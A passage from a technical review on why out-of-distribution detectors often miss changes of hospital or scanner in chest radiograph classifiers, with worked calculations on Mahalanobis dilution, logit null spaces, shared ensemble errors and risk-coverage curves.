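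Other work looks for scanner changes more directly, without using the diagnostic classifier. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) describes a separate generative network that examines small patches of a radiograph for signs that it was acquired in an unfamiliar way. Its test data include a new dataset of images taken under different settings and BIMCV-COVID19+, a Spanish collection with images from several imaging systems. Karimi and colleagues object that the method overlooks abnormalities that extend across the whole image and struggles with unfamiliar devices. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* uses PadChest's two scanners, which took 40% and 60% of its images. It varies the share from each scanner to create shifts of different strengths, but aims to detect a change in a whole test set rather than score single images.

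### What else separates two public datasets

The implied AUROC is 0.92 for NIH against PadChest, compared with 0.58 for pacemakers. NIH and PadChest images differ in view, file preparation, patients and scanners, and any of these differences could raise the AUROC.

The effect of the view alone can be large. The formula for prevalence shift also works for views, with the share of AP images in place of the prevalence. AP images make up 38% of the NIH test images that Chapagai and colleagues used and 84% of the CheXpert images with a recorded view. A detector that responded only to the view, and separated AP from PA perfectly, would have a detection AUROC of

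0.5 + (0.84 − 0.38) × 0.5 = 0.73

This is higher than any softmax, dropout or ensemble score in the table of CheXpert tests, and it requires no response to the scanner. Lateral images can have a similar effect. About a third of MIMIC-CXR images are lateral and no NIH images are, so a detector that recognised only lateral views would reach 0.67 if nobody removed them. Bustos and colleagues list six views in PadChest. If lateral images remained in the sample that Zamzmi and colleagues tested, they would explain some of the flags, but they could explain all of the 85.2% only if they made up most of the sample.

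*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes this problem by using only PA images to compare MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, PadChest and NIH, because view is a well-known source of differences between datasets. This leaves fewer images, and perhaps healthier patients, since portable machines usually take AP views.

The images in the JPEG release of MIMIC-CXR are histogram-equalised, which poses another problem. An equalised image has a mean grey level near 127.5 on the usual 0 to 255 scale and a standard deviation near 74, whatever the patient or scanner, unless a large area has a single shade. There is no reason to expect NIH images to cluster around these values. A rule that checked only the mean and standard deviation might therefore separate MIMIC-CXR from NIH files quite well without detecting any difference between the scanners.

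Resizing also leaves traces. For a 320 × 320 classifier, an NIH image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels shrinks by a factor of 3.2. An image from the small version of CheXpert, at roughly 390 × 320, hardly shrinks in one direction but loses 18% in the other if the software squeezes it into a square. Squeezing changes the proportions of the chest, and a heart that looks narrower or wider than usual affects both the detector and the diagnosis of cardiomegaly. The different resizing steps can also leave the two images with different amounts of fine noise and sharpness.

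Borders, printed text, side markers and the black boxes that cover patient details may also reveal where an image came from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies "Name That Dataset", a game from research on photographs, to NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. The player, usually a network, has to say which collection an image came from. The paper observes that even one randomly chosen image from each collection shows possible giveaways. Cropping the edges would remove some of them but probably not all, because Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

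To check how much of a score comes from file preparation, researchers could take NIH test images, which the detector should pass, and equalise and compress them as MIMIC-CXR does. If the detector then flags them at nearly the same rate as real MIMIC-CXR images, the conversion alone is enough to explain the result. Conversely, because MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are available as DICOM files, researchers could convert both in the same way, keep only PA images of adults, and measure how much of the detection AUROC remains.

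Even a score that passed both checks could reflect differences between the patients. A narrower test would compute a softmax score, an ensemble score and a distance score on the matched images that Stammel and colleagues used from PadChest's two scanners. This would show how strongly each score responds to an unfamiliar scanner. Researchers would first have to crop or paint over the text printed on some of the non-Philips images.

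## Why a change of hospital often goes unflagged

Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to name the hospital a radiograph came from is almost always right. Similarly, *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias with Bias-regularized Learning* (2019) reports that a simple convolutional network identified the source of more than 550,000 images from NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR almost perfectly. Detectors built at a single hospital flag a change of hospital much less reliably. In the few direct tests, they flagged between 16% and 85% of genuine radiographs from another hospital, and the usual scores missed most pacemakers.

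The experiments in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* removed easy clues to which collection an image came from. They used 100,000 frontal images from each of four collections (NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest), all saved at the same size and compression. One version cropped each image to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners, where most markers and other artefacts sit. Other versions kept only the heart and lung tissue or replaced the radiograph with a drawing of the organs. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100; guessing among the four collections would score about 25.

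| What the network received | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6 | 61.3 |
| Filled shapes of the organs | 86.6 | 68.4 |

An outline has no grey levels, so differences in contrast between scanners can't directly explain the 88.6. The outlines still reflect the patient's build and posture, the view, and any squeezing of rectangular images into squares. The software may also have drawn them slightly differently for each collection.

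A detector has no examples from the second hospital to learn from, and its formula fixes in advance how much each kind of difference counts. A real difference can count for little for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same image.

### One changed feature among a thousand

Consider an idealised Mahalanobis detector with 1,024 features, as in DenseNet-121. At the training hospital, the features are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The new hospital raises one feature by 3 standard deviations and leaves the rest alone. The squared distance is then a plain sum:

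d² = h_1² + h_2² + … + h_1024²

At the training hospital, each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so d² averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of √2,048, or about 45. At the new hospital, the shifted feature contributes 10 on average instead of 1. The rise of 9 is small compared with the ordinary spread of 45. The difference between a random shifted image and a random ordinary one has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 64, which gives

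detection AUROC ≈ Φ(9/64) ≈ 0.56

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images would flag about 8% of shifted ones.

Detecting the shift would be much easier if we knew which feature to monitor. That feature alone gives an AUROC of Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98, and a threshold on it with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 91% of the shifted images. Training the network on labelled images from both hospitals in effect identifies that feature.

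Testing images in batches also makes the shift easier to detect. Over 200 images, the average of d² has a standard error of 45/√200 ≈ 3.2, so the same shift puts it about 2.8 standard errors above normal. Averaging the feature vectors before computing the distance works even better, because noise in the individual features mostly cancels while the shift stays at 3. The squared distance of the averaged vector, multiplied by 200 to restore the usual scale, rises by 1,800 against the same spread of 45. A batch test can therefore detect with near certainty a change that single-image scores almost always miss.

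In this ideal case, detection depends only on the total squared shift, so the way the shift is distributed over the features makes no difference:

| Change at the new hospital | Rise in d² | Detection AUROC | Flagged at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, by 3 standard deviations | 9 | 0.56 | 8% |
| Every feature, by 0.1 | 10 | 0.56 | 8% |
| Ten features, by 3 | 90 | 0.91 | 62% |
| Every feature, by 0.3 | 92 | 0.92 | 63% |

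Dilution therefore can't hide a moderate change in every feature. A new scanner or a different file conversion may well cause such a change, which could be why Zamzmi and colleagues' detector flagged so many PadChest images. Dilution better explains why detectors miss pacemakers, which affect a small part of the image and perhaps only a few features.

Real features are correlated. If they follow bell curves and the covariance matrix is accurate, we can convert them into uncorrelated directions of equal variance and apply the same calculation to those directions. A change in the original features can then add much more or much less to the squared distance than it would if the features were independent. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, raising one of them by 3 adds 47, because the two usually rise and fall together. Raising both by 3 adds only 9.5, compared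 with 18 if they were independent.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found dilution in a trained network. They used CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, two sets of small photographs with different object classes, and split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from uncorrelated directions. The unfamiliar photographs were further out than familiar ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about as far out in all the others. Those other directions contributed much of the total distance, and the detection AUROC was 0.75. In a simulation where only one direction separated the two groups, the AUROC was 0.83.

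Their remedy is to subtract a second distance, measured from the average of all training images regardless of class:

relative d² = d² to the nearest class − d² to the whole training set

Using the relative distance raised the AUROC to 0.81 on the photographs and to 1.00 in the simulation. But with a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.931, lower than the plain distance's 0.944.

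The remedy may also be a poor fit for scanner shift. It cancels directions in which the classes don't differ, and a scanner could easily change the features in those directions. The shift would then affect both distances and mostly cancel out in their difference. For a detector with a single mean for all radiographs, the two distances are identical and the score is always zero.

Other work on photographs suggests that the useful directions differ between networks. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) repeated the detection test using only some of the directions. A few were enough for some networks, while others needed most of them. For one vision transformer, the best results came mainly from the directions with the smallest variance, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found.

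Real features don't follow bell curves exactly either. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the length of the feature vector varies in ways that violate this assumption and worsen detection. If the 1,792 features in Almughamisi and colleagues' radiograph classifier were independent and followed bell curves, 5% of ordinary images would have a distance above 43.5. Their actual threshold was 55.56, so ordinary radiographs varied much more than the calculation allows. Part of the reason is that their formula ignores correlations between features, which makes the total fluctuate more. This wider spread makes a small shift even harder to detect.

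### Changes that cancel out in the logits

Scores computed from the outputs have a different limitation. For all fourteen findings together, the logits are

z = Wh + b

where W is a matrix with one row of weights for each finding. Suppose that the new hospital changes the feature vector by δ. The new logits are

z′ = W(h + δ) + b = z + Wδ

If Wδ = 0, the logits stay exactly the same, however large δ is. Such changes form the null space of W. For example, with a single finding and z = h_1 − h_2, raising both features by 3 has no effect on z.

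The weight matrix has fourteen rows, so its null space has at least 1,010 of the 1,024 dimensions. A change in the feature vector h that lies within the null space leaves the logits z the same. The maximum probability, entropy, energy and JointEnergy are all calculated from z alone, so they can't detect such a change. A Mahalanobis distance can, because it uses h.

ODIN and Monte Carlo dropout are partial exceptions. ODIN's pixel changes depend on how the whole network responds to the image, and the network can respond differently to two images with the same logits. This could partly explain why ODIN beat the other output scores on pacemakers, but nobody seems to have tested it. If Monte Carlo dropout acts on the last hidden layer, it removes some terms from each weighted sum, so changes that cancelled in the full sum may no longer cancel.

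Real changes rarely lie entirely in the null space. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a feature change affects the logits. They altered NIH radiographs in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur, noise and rotation, and tested two DenseNet-121 classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR. For a typical alteration, only about 13% of the squared change in the features could affect the logits of the five findings they studied, and the rest lay in the null space.

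Only 0.5% of a change in a random direction would fall in the part that affects the logits, so the alterations affected the logits about 26 times as strongly as chance would predict (in squared terms). These alterations were artificial edits to images, and the share could be different for an actual change of hospital.

Over 90% of the variance in the five logits also lay along a single direction, so they mostly rose and fell together. A detector that used all five would have little more information than a single number provides.

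A shift that cancels out completely also leaves every probability and every positive call unchanged. Failing to flag it then does no harm to diagnosis, but a hospital that wants to know about a new scanner won't learn of it from the outputs.

Research on blood-cell images suggests that scanner differences are mostly, but not entirely, separate from the directions a classifier uses. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), 3% to 16% of the variation that separated cell types lay in the three main scanner directions. Removing those directions and retraining the linear classifier on images from the original scanner raised its score on other scanners by 0.13 to 0.15 for three general-purpose networks, and by 0.05 or less for two medical ones. The classifiers for the general-purpose networks had evidently been using some scanner information, despite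 the small overlap.

### Shifts that make the classifier more confident

If Wδ isn't zero, the logits change, but the output scores may still not show that the image is unusual. A prediction is least certain at a logit of 0 and becomes more certain as the logit moves away from 0 in either direction. Suppose an image with edema has a logit of 0.5, which is a probability of 62%. If the new scanner lowers the logit by 3, the probability drops to 8%. The entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.27, so a detector that flags high entropy would be less likely to flag this image than before, even though the classifier now misses the edema.

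Something like this probably happened to the edema cases at Stanford that Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet missed. The drop in these cases' logits estimated earlier is large enough to move many of the images past the uncertain range, so that the classifier confidently predicts no edema.

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors by training a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and testing both on MIMIC-CXR. For pneumothorax, the diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.836 for the ResNet and from 0.935 to 0.810 for the DenseNet. When the classifiers were wrong about a pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR, their average confidence was still about 0.8. Zhang and colleagues don't give the same figure for CheXpert, so we can't tell whether the change of hospital made the errors more confident.

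To find a cause, Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that raised an output. The map was centred on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 images where the DenseNet confidently and correctly predicted pneumothorax, and in all eight of its confident false positives. They conclude that the network had learned a template from CheXpert, where catheters inserted on the right side may have caused many of the cases. An image that matches the template gets a high probability whether or not there is air around the lung.

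There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Zhang and colleagues randomly mirrored training images left to right, which should make it hard for a network to learn a template for one side. The maps are coarse, and eight images is a small sample. Some of the apparent false positives may also be correct, since the labels came from text mining and the study treated any finding the report didn't mention as absent.

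Calibration at the training hospital can make such errors look more certain. Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each finding on 202 CheXpert images and got values between 0.75 and 0.82. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. On MIMIC-CXR, this scaling raised the average confidence of wrong predictions for both findings and both networks, for example from 0.72 to 0.76 for the ResNet's effusion errors. Scaling doesn't change how images rank on a single finding, so it wouldn't hide errors from a detector whose threshold was adjusted to match, but it would affect a radiologist who reads the percentages.

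### What the network was trained to do

A diagnostic classifier's feature vector contains what was useful in training. That need not include information about the scanner, unless the scanner helps to predict disease, as it did at Mount Sinai. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a different task would give a better detector. They used fetal ultrasound, which differs from radiography in many ways, but their design is unusually clear.

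One study trained networks on the same images for four tasks. The main task was to recognise whether an image showed the fetus's abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. The other three were to identify the scanner (one of three GE models), the type of image, and the mother's weight group. Each task was tested with eight uncertainty scores, including softmax entropy, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and two scores based on features. With five random starts, this came to 160 networks. The shifted images came from two datasets, one from another site with similar scanners and one from African clinics with less advanced scanners and poorer image quality.

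For almost every score, the networks trained to identify scanners detected both datasets best. The networks trained on the main task, which a developer would normally use, were almost never the best. Learning to identify scanners presumably makes a network use texture and noise, which also change when an unfamiliar machine takes the image. A developer needs no images from the new sites for this, only the scanner models recorded at the training hospital, provided that it has more than one.

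The scanner networks' advantage depended on the kind of shift. When the unfamiliar images came from the training hospital but showed other parts of the fetus, the main task gave by far the best detector. Wong and colleagues also tested a more practical use of the scores, deciding when the main classifier should abstain, and measured its accuracy on the remaining images. Scores from the main task generally led to higher accuracy, even on the two datasets where the scanner networks had detected the shift better.

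The closest counterpart for chest radiographs is in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, though it compares batches of images and doesn't train a network to identify scanners. The study compared 2,000 reference images with batches of 100 to 1,000 new ones. One detector used the outputs of a pneumonia classifier, and others used features from five networks, including the pneumonia classifier itself, a network with random weights, and a self-supervised network, which was trained on radiographs without labels. Self-supervised training can, for example, teach a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image.

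When the researchers changed the share of female patients, the output detector flagged fewer than 5% of the shifts, which is about the test's expected false alarm rate. It also did substantially worse than most of the feature detectors when they changed the mix of images from PadChest's two scanners. The feature detectors' results depended strongly on which network supplied the features, and the researchers recommend features from self-supervised networks for detecting subtle changes in appearance.

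This is consistent with the ultrasound study's finding that diagnostic training isn't the best preparation for detecting a change of scanner. But the same paper cites an earlier benchmark on retinal photographs in which comparing outputs was more accurate than comparing features.

### Changes that resemble what the classifier looks for

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when changes are subtle, an object is often harder for a detector to detect the less it resembles anything in the training images. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit walk past.

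Their radiograph experiment used classifiers trained on 5,213 CheXpert images without medical devices to tell cardiomegaly from a normal chest. The heart appears bright in these images. They added a square covering 1% of the area at a random position in each of 1,282 test images and varied its brightness. A Mahalanobis detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones, and its detection AUROC fell by 6.3% on average as the squares went from the brightest setting to the darkest.

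Anthony and colleagues tested whether bright squares are easier to detect in any radiograph by darkening the heart in every training image and training new classifiers. Dark squares then became easier to detect than bright ones, with a difference of 4.3%. The squares hadn't changed, so the effect depended on what the classifier had learned. Both results are averages over 25 networks and use the layer that worked best, so a developer without example outliers to choose that layer might do worse.

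They then tested 40 detectors on real artefacts in other kinds of images, mainly photographs of skin lesions with ink marks or colour charts in them. Artefacts with colours close to a lesion's were usually easier to detect. For the Mahalanobis detector, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The difference remained when they recoloured the charts digitally, so it wasn't due to which photographs contained which colour.

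Feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when going from similar to dissimilar colours, while confidence-based detectors lost 1.5. With dissimilar colours, neither type was better on both colour charts and ink. On colour charts, seven feature-based detectors had an AUROC above 0.90, while the best confidence-based detector reached 0.77. On ink, the median AUROC was 0.64 for feature-based detectors and 0.72 for confidence-based ones.

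Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to the way many detectors weight directions in feature space. Differences in artefact colour tended to lie along directions in which the training images vary a lot. A Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so a change of 3 units adds 9 to the squared distance in a direction with variance 1, but only 1 in a direction with variance 9. When the researchers removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the gap between similar and dissimilar colours narrowed for several detectors. The correlation between a direction's variance and its sensitivity to colour was moderate, at 0.47, so the weighting is probably not the whole cause.

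None of these tests involved a change of hospital, and the paper distinguishes its artefacts from data collected on a new device or at a new site. Still, the mechanism could apply to scanners. Radiographs within one hospital already differ a good deal in exposure and contrast, so the features probably vary a lot along the corresponding directions. If a new scanner mainly makes images darker or flatter, a Mahalanobis detector may give that change little weight. The experiment would be worth repeating with whole-image changes in contrast instead of squares.

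### Ensembles that share a mistake

The networks in an ensemble are supposed to disagree on unfamiliar images, because the training data don't determine how to classify them, so disagreement should reveal such images. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that demonstrations of this idea tend to use low-dimensional toy data. With convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, disagreement was poor at detecting unfamiliar images in all three sets tested.

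Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. To see why, write the error in the logit of network m at a new hospital as

e_m = s + u_m

where s is the error that all the networks share and u_m is specific to one of them. Disagreement depends only on the differences between the u_m, so a large s doesn't affect it when measured on the logits. Averaging the networks reduces the u_m and leaves s as it was.

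The hospital shortcut from the pneumonia study could produce a large s. Suppose that five networks, trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai, have all learned to add 3.8 to the pneumonia logit when an image looks like one from Mount Sinai. A third hospital has a scanner similar to Mount Sinai's but much less pneumonia. If an image from this hospital should have a logit of 0 (a probability of 50%), all five networks give it about 98%. Their disagreement is zero and the entropy of their average is low, so the ensemble would score the image as an easy case.

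Networks trained separately may well learn the same shortcut. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, attribute this to the usual training methods' bias towards simple features, which limits how much the networks differ. A scanner's grey levels or a marker in the corner of the image is probably simpler to learn than the signs of pneumonia. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that networks that converge to similar solutions give a narrow uncertainty range even when their shared prediction is wrong.

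There is little direct evidence for chest radiographs. The ensemble's gain in Anthony and Kamnitsas's pacemaker test was tiny, as one would expect if its three networks shared most of their errors, but the paper doesn't report how much the networks disagreed.

Pagliardini and colleagues propose training the networks to agree on the training images and disagree on a set of unlabelled images from elsewhere. If one network relies on the scanner, training then pushes another to rely on something else. The difficulty for a developer is obtaining suitable unlabelled images, since the obvious choice would be radiographs from the new hospital.

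*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) avoids this by generating the images artificially. In a test with coloured shapes, where colour was the shortcut, only about 1% to 7% more of the networks stopped relying on colour when more generated images were used. When the networks disagreed more, their average accuracy on images like the training ones was also lower. A hospital might accept lower accuracy in a separate detector, but probably not in the classifier that makes the diagnoses.

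### Ordinary images in a different mix

Sometimes a detector misses a change of hospital because no single image is unusual, as in the earlier example where the prevalence of effusion rises from 12% to 40% and nothing else changes.

This change is easy to see in a batch, even with an imperfect classifier. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% for effusion, the share of positive calls would rise from about 23% to 41%, which is about 6 standard errors in a batch of 200 images. The batch experiments in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* are consistent with this example, since comparing outputs worked much better than comparing features when prevalence changed. The opposite was true for changes in scanner and sex.

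More positive calls could also come from a new scanner raising the logits, rather than from higher prevalence. To tell these apart, the researchers estimate the new prevalence from the outputs and resample the reference images to match it. If the features of the resampled and new images no longer differ, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If a difference remains, the appearance of the images must have changed too. The prevalence estimate assumes that the classifier's outputs have not changed for images with the disease or for images without it, so a strong scanner effect could distort the estimate.

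A change in the mix of findings can also hide a change in the images. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly their DenseNet's heat maps were concentrated on the chest for findings that the classifier called positive. The average over all findings hardly differed between NIH and CheXpert, but the measure fell for five of the six individual findings they could compare, including cardiomegaly and pneumothorax. The different proportions of each finding at the two hospitals cancelled out this fall in the average. A monitor that tracked only the average would have missed it.

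Changes in labelling rules are harder still to detect, because no number of images can reveal them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, counted uncertain findings as positive when training on CheXpert but excluded them when testing on MIMIC-CXR, which removed 133 of the 1,835 test images for effusion. Counting those cases as positive in testing would probably have changed the measured AUROC, even with the same classifier and the same radiographs. To find such a difference, a hospital has to compare the labelling rules themselves or have radiologists relabel a sample of images under one rule.

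## Detecting wrong predictions instead of unfamiliar images

A classifier can read an unusual image correctly. For example, it can detect an obvious effusion in a patient with a pacemaker, because the metal case has no bearing on the fluid. Classifiers also commonly make mistakes on familiar images. On a set of NIH test images, 5,908 of the 9,296 positive calls from the DenseNet of Chapagai and colleagues were wrong according to the NIH labels. These images came from the training hospital, so there is no particular reason to expect a detector of unfamiliar images to flag the ones that the classifier got wrong.

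Even a detector that recognised every image from a new hospital would be poor at finding errors. Say that half of the images come from the training hospital, where the classifier is wrong on 20%, and half from a new hospital, where it is wrong on 30%. The new hospital then supplies 60% of the wrong predictions, and the training hospital supplies 53% of the correct ones. If the warning score depends only on the hospital, its detection AUROC is 1, but its error-detection AUROC is

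(0.60 + 0.53) / 2 ≈ 0.57

Researchers therefore need to measure the two abilities separately. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) does this for images with unfamiliar artefacts, using one AUROC for detecting the artefacts and another for detecting wrong predictions.

### Risk and coverage with ten radiographs

A hospital that can't check every prediction could accept the ones with the highest confidence and send the other images to a radiologist. This is selective classification, which *ShiftGuard* (2026) traces to Chow's "reject option" and El-Yaniv and Wiener's later formal treatment. Coverage is the share of images whose predictions the hospital accepts, and risk is the error rate among those predictions.

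Suppose a classifier is right on seven radiographs out of ten. We rank them from most to least confident and accept one more at each step:

| Images accepted | Latest prediction | Errors so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | Right | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | Right | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | Wrong | 2 | 0.250 |
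| 9 | Right | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | Wrong | 3 | 0.300 |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against the share of images accepted. At 70% coverage, the radiologist reads the last three images, two of which the classifier got wrong, and the classifier made one error on the other seven.

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.153, and lower is better. A random order would average 0.30, the overall error rate, and a perfect order, with all three errors at the bottom, would give 0.065. The error-detection AUROC for the same ranking is 0.76, because the right prediction has the higher confidence in 16 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction.

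AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on its confidence score. Suppose another classifier makes only one mistake on the ten images but assigns its confidence scores at random. Its AURC averages 0.10, better than the first classifier's 0.153, even though random scores can't help detect errors. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) warn in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* that an ensemble can therefore appear better at detecting errors when it merely makes fewer of them.

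Two variants of AURC are also in use. Excess AURC subtracts the best value possible with the same number of errors, which leaves 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088 in the example. Generalized AURC divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images instead of only the accepted ones, which gives less weight to a single very confident mistake. An error on the most confident of the ten images adds 0.29 to the ordinary AURC but only 0.10 to the generalized version. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both the ordinary and generalized versions.

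A hospital choosing between complete systems can reasonably compare them by AURC, since fewer errors are useful whether the classifier or the confidence score is responsible. The error-detection AUROC is more informative for choosing the best confidence score for a given classifier.

### Confidence scores at a held-out site

Bungert and colleagues compared confidence scores on their pooled data from CheXpert, NIH and MIMIC-CXR, with NIH or CheXpert held out as the new site. They kept only the classes common to all three and trained a DenseNet-121 with a softmax output and dropout.

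The comparison included softmax and dropout scores, along with three methods that learn to estimate confidence. ConfidNet is an extra network that predicts the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. Deep Gamblers adds an output that lets the classifier decline to make a prediction. The third method, by DeVries and Taylor, trains the classifier to produce a confidence value with each prediction. The table shows AURC in percent, averaged over three training runs. The corruptions were changes in brightness, blur, noise and elastic distortion.

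| Confidence score | No shift | Corrupted images | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Softmax entropy | 15.5 | 18.9 | 23.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, maximum of the average | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 14.7 | 18.4 | 23.5 |
| Deep Gamblers, its own score | 19.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |
| Deep Gamblers training, dropout score | 14.4 | 19.0 | 24.4 |

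Changing the site raised the softmax score's AURC by 7.8 points, and dropout reversed only one point of that increase. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably prevents silent failures.

A developer who chose a method by its results on images from the training sites would have chosen poorly. Deep Gamblers training with a dropout score had the lowest AURC without a shift, but it did worse than plain softmax at the new site. The same happened to the method by DeVries and Taylor. The differences are small, so the exact ranking of the methods may not be reliable, but an advantage at the training sites does not guarantee one elsewhere.

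The rise in AURC from 15.3% to 23.1% could come from more classification errors, poorer ranking of those errors by the confidence score, or both, and AURC alone can't separate the two. A 51% increase in errors would produce the whole rise if, at each level of coverage, confidence lowered the error rate by the same proportion as before.

An average over several shifts can hide opposite effects. Dropout made the results worse on darkened radiographs at every intensity, whichever score it was combined with, and better on brightened ones. On photographs of skin lesions, the method by DeVries and Taylor was the best for one held-out clinic but fell behind for the other. A hospital that doesn't know how its scanner differs from the training scanners can't tell in advance whether such a method will help.

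The skin results also suggest that new kinds of disease can be much more dangerous than new clinics. The softmax AURC was 0.5% without a shift and 0.8% for unfamiliar clinics, but 49.3% for unfamiliar types of lesion, about as bad as tossing a coin. Many of the unfamiliar benign lesions looked like the malignant ones in the training set. The benchmark included no comparable test on radiographs, so we don't know whether tuberculosis, for example, would cause as many confident errors in a classifier trained without it.

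The comparison also leaves out deep ensembles and Mahalanobis distance. Bernhardt and colleagues tested ensembles and two scores based on distances between features, but mostly without a change of site. They compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including 26,684 chest radiographs labelled for pneumonia-like opacities. The scores detected errors with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but none of the alternatives consistently beat the softmax score. Two other network architectures gave the same result.

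Three-network ensembles were more accurate than single networks, raising the diagnostic AUROC on the pneumonia task from 0.871 to 0.877. Across the datasets, however, they were not consistently better at identifying their remaining errors. Some indirect evidence suggests that this also holds after a change of hospital. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) cites a study in which simple uncertainty scores from one model did better than ensembling when a medical vision-language model moved from MIMIC-CXR to PadChest.

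One of the distance scores, TrustScore, compares the distance to the nearest training image of another class with the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. It worked well on several datasets but much worse than softmax on the pneumonia radiographs, where the classes overlapped in feature space. If images with and without pneumonia lie close together, being close to the predicted class is weak evidence that the prediction is right. Berger and colleagues had given a similar explanation for why Mahalanobis distance failed to detect fractures.

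Better calibration doesn't solve the ranking problem either. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models with identical predictions and the same confidence ranking. One was well calibrated, and the other had at least 90% confidence in every prediction. Their average calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had an error-detection AUROC of 0.82.

### Wrong positive calls and missed findings

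The most detailed results on individual errors after a change of hospital come from Chapagai and colleagues. They treated each pair of a radiograph and a finding as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model across NIH, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. Their confidence score is the distance of the output from the operating threshold t, measured in logits:

confidence = |log(p / (1 − p)) − log(t / (1 − t))|

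If the threshold is 0.70, an output of 0.72 is a positive prediction with very low confidence, about 0.10 on this scale, although the raw probability would make it look fairly certain.

Chapagai and colleagues measured positive and negative calls separately, because a wrong positive call is a false alarm and a wrong negative call is a missed finding. The NIH rows cover half of the test patients because the researchers used the other half to fit combinations of scores.

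| Classifier and test site | Positive calls that were wrong | Error-detection AUROC, positive calls | Negative calls that missed a finding | Error-detection AUROC, negative calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 64% | 0.646 | 3.4% | 0.830 |
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 47% | 0.607 | 11.3% | 0.697 |
| DenseNet, VinDr-CXR | 57% | 0.685 | 2.8% | 0.842 |
| Transformer, NIH | 65% | 0.660 | 3.4% | 0.817 |
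| Transformer, CheXpert | 49% | 0.656 | 9.8% | 0.585 |
| Transformer, VinDr-CXR | 63% | 0.681 | 2.7% | 0.814 |

Confidence was a modest but fairly stable way to tell correct positive predictions from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.69. It worked slightly better in Hanoi than at NIH for both networks, perhaps because the Hanoi labels are cleaner.

Differences between findings also account for part of the link between confidence and correctness. If calls for one finding are more confident and more often right than calls for another, confidence will separate right from wrong calls overall, even if it doesn't for either finding alone. Within individual finding-site pairs, confidence separated right from wrong calls better than chance in 14 of 20 pairs for the DenseNet and 18 of 23 for the transformer.

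In Hanoi, the DenseNet made 1,160 positive calls, of which 656 (56.6%) were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half left 580 calls, of which about 244 (42.1%) were still wrong. The discarded half contained about 412 false alarms but also 168 correct calls, a third of all the correct ones, so the hospital would need a radiologist to review it. Across the two networks and three sites, this filtering lowered the share of positive calls that were wrong by 6 to 14 percentage points.

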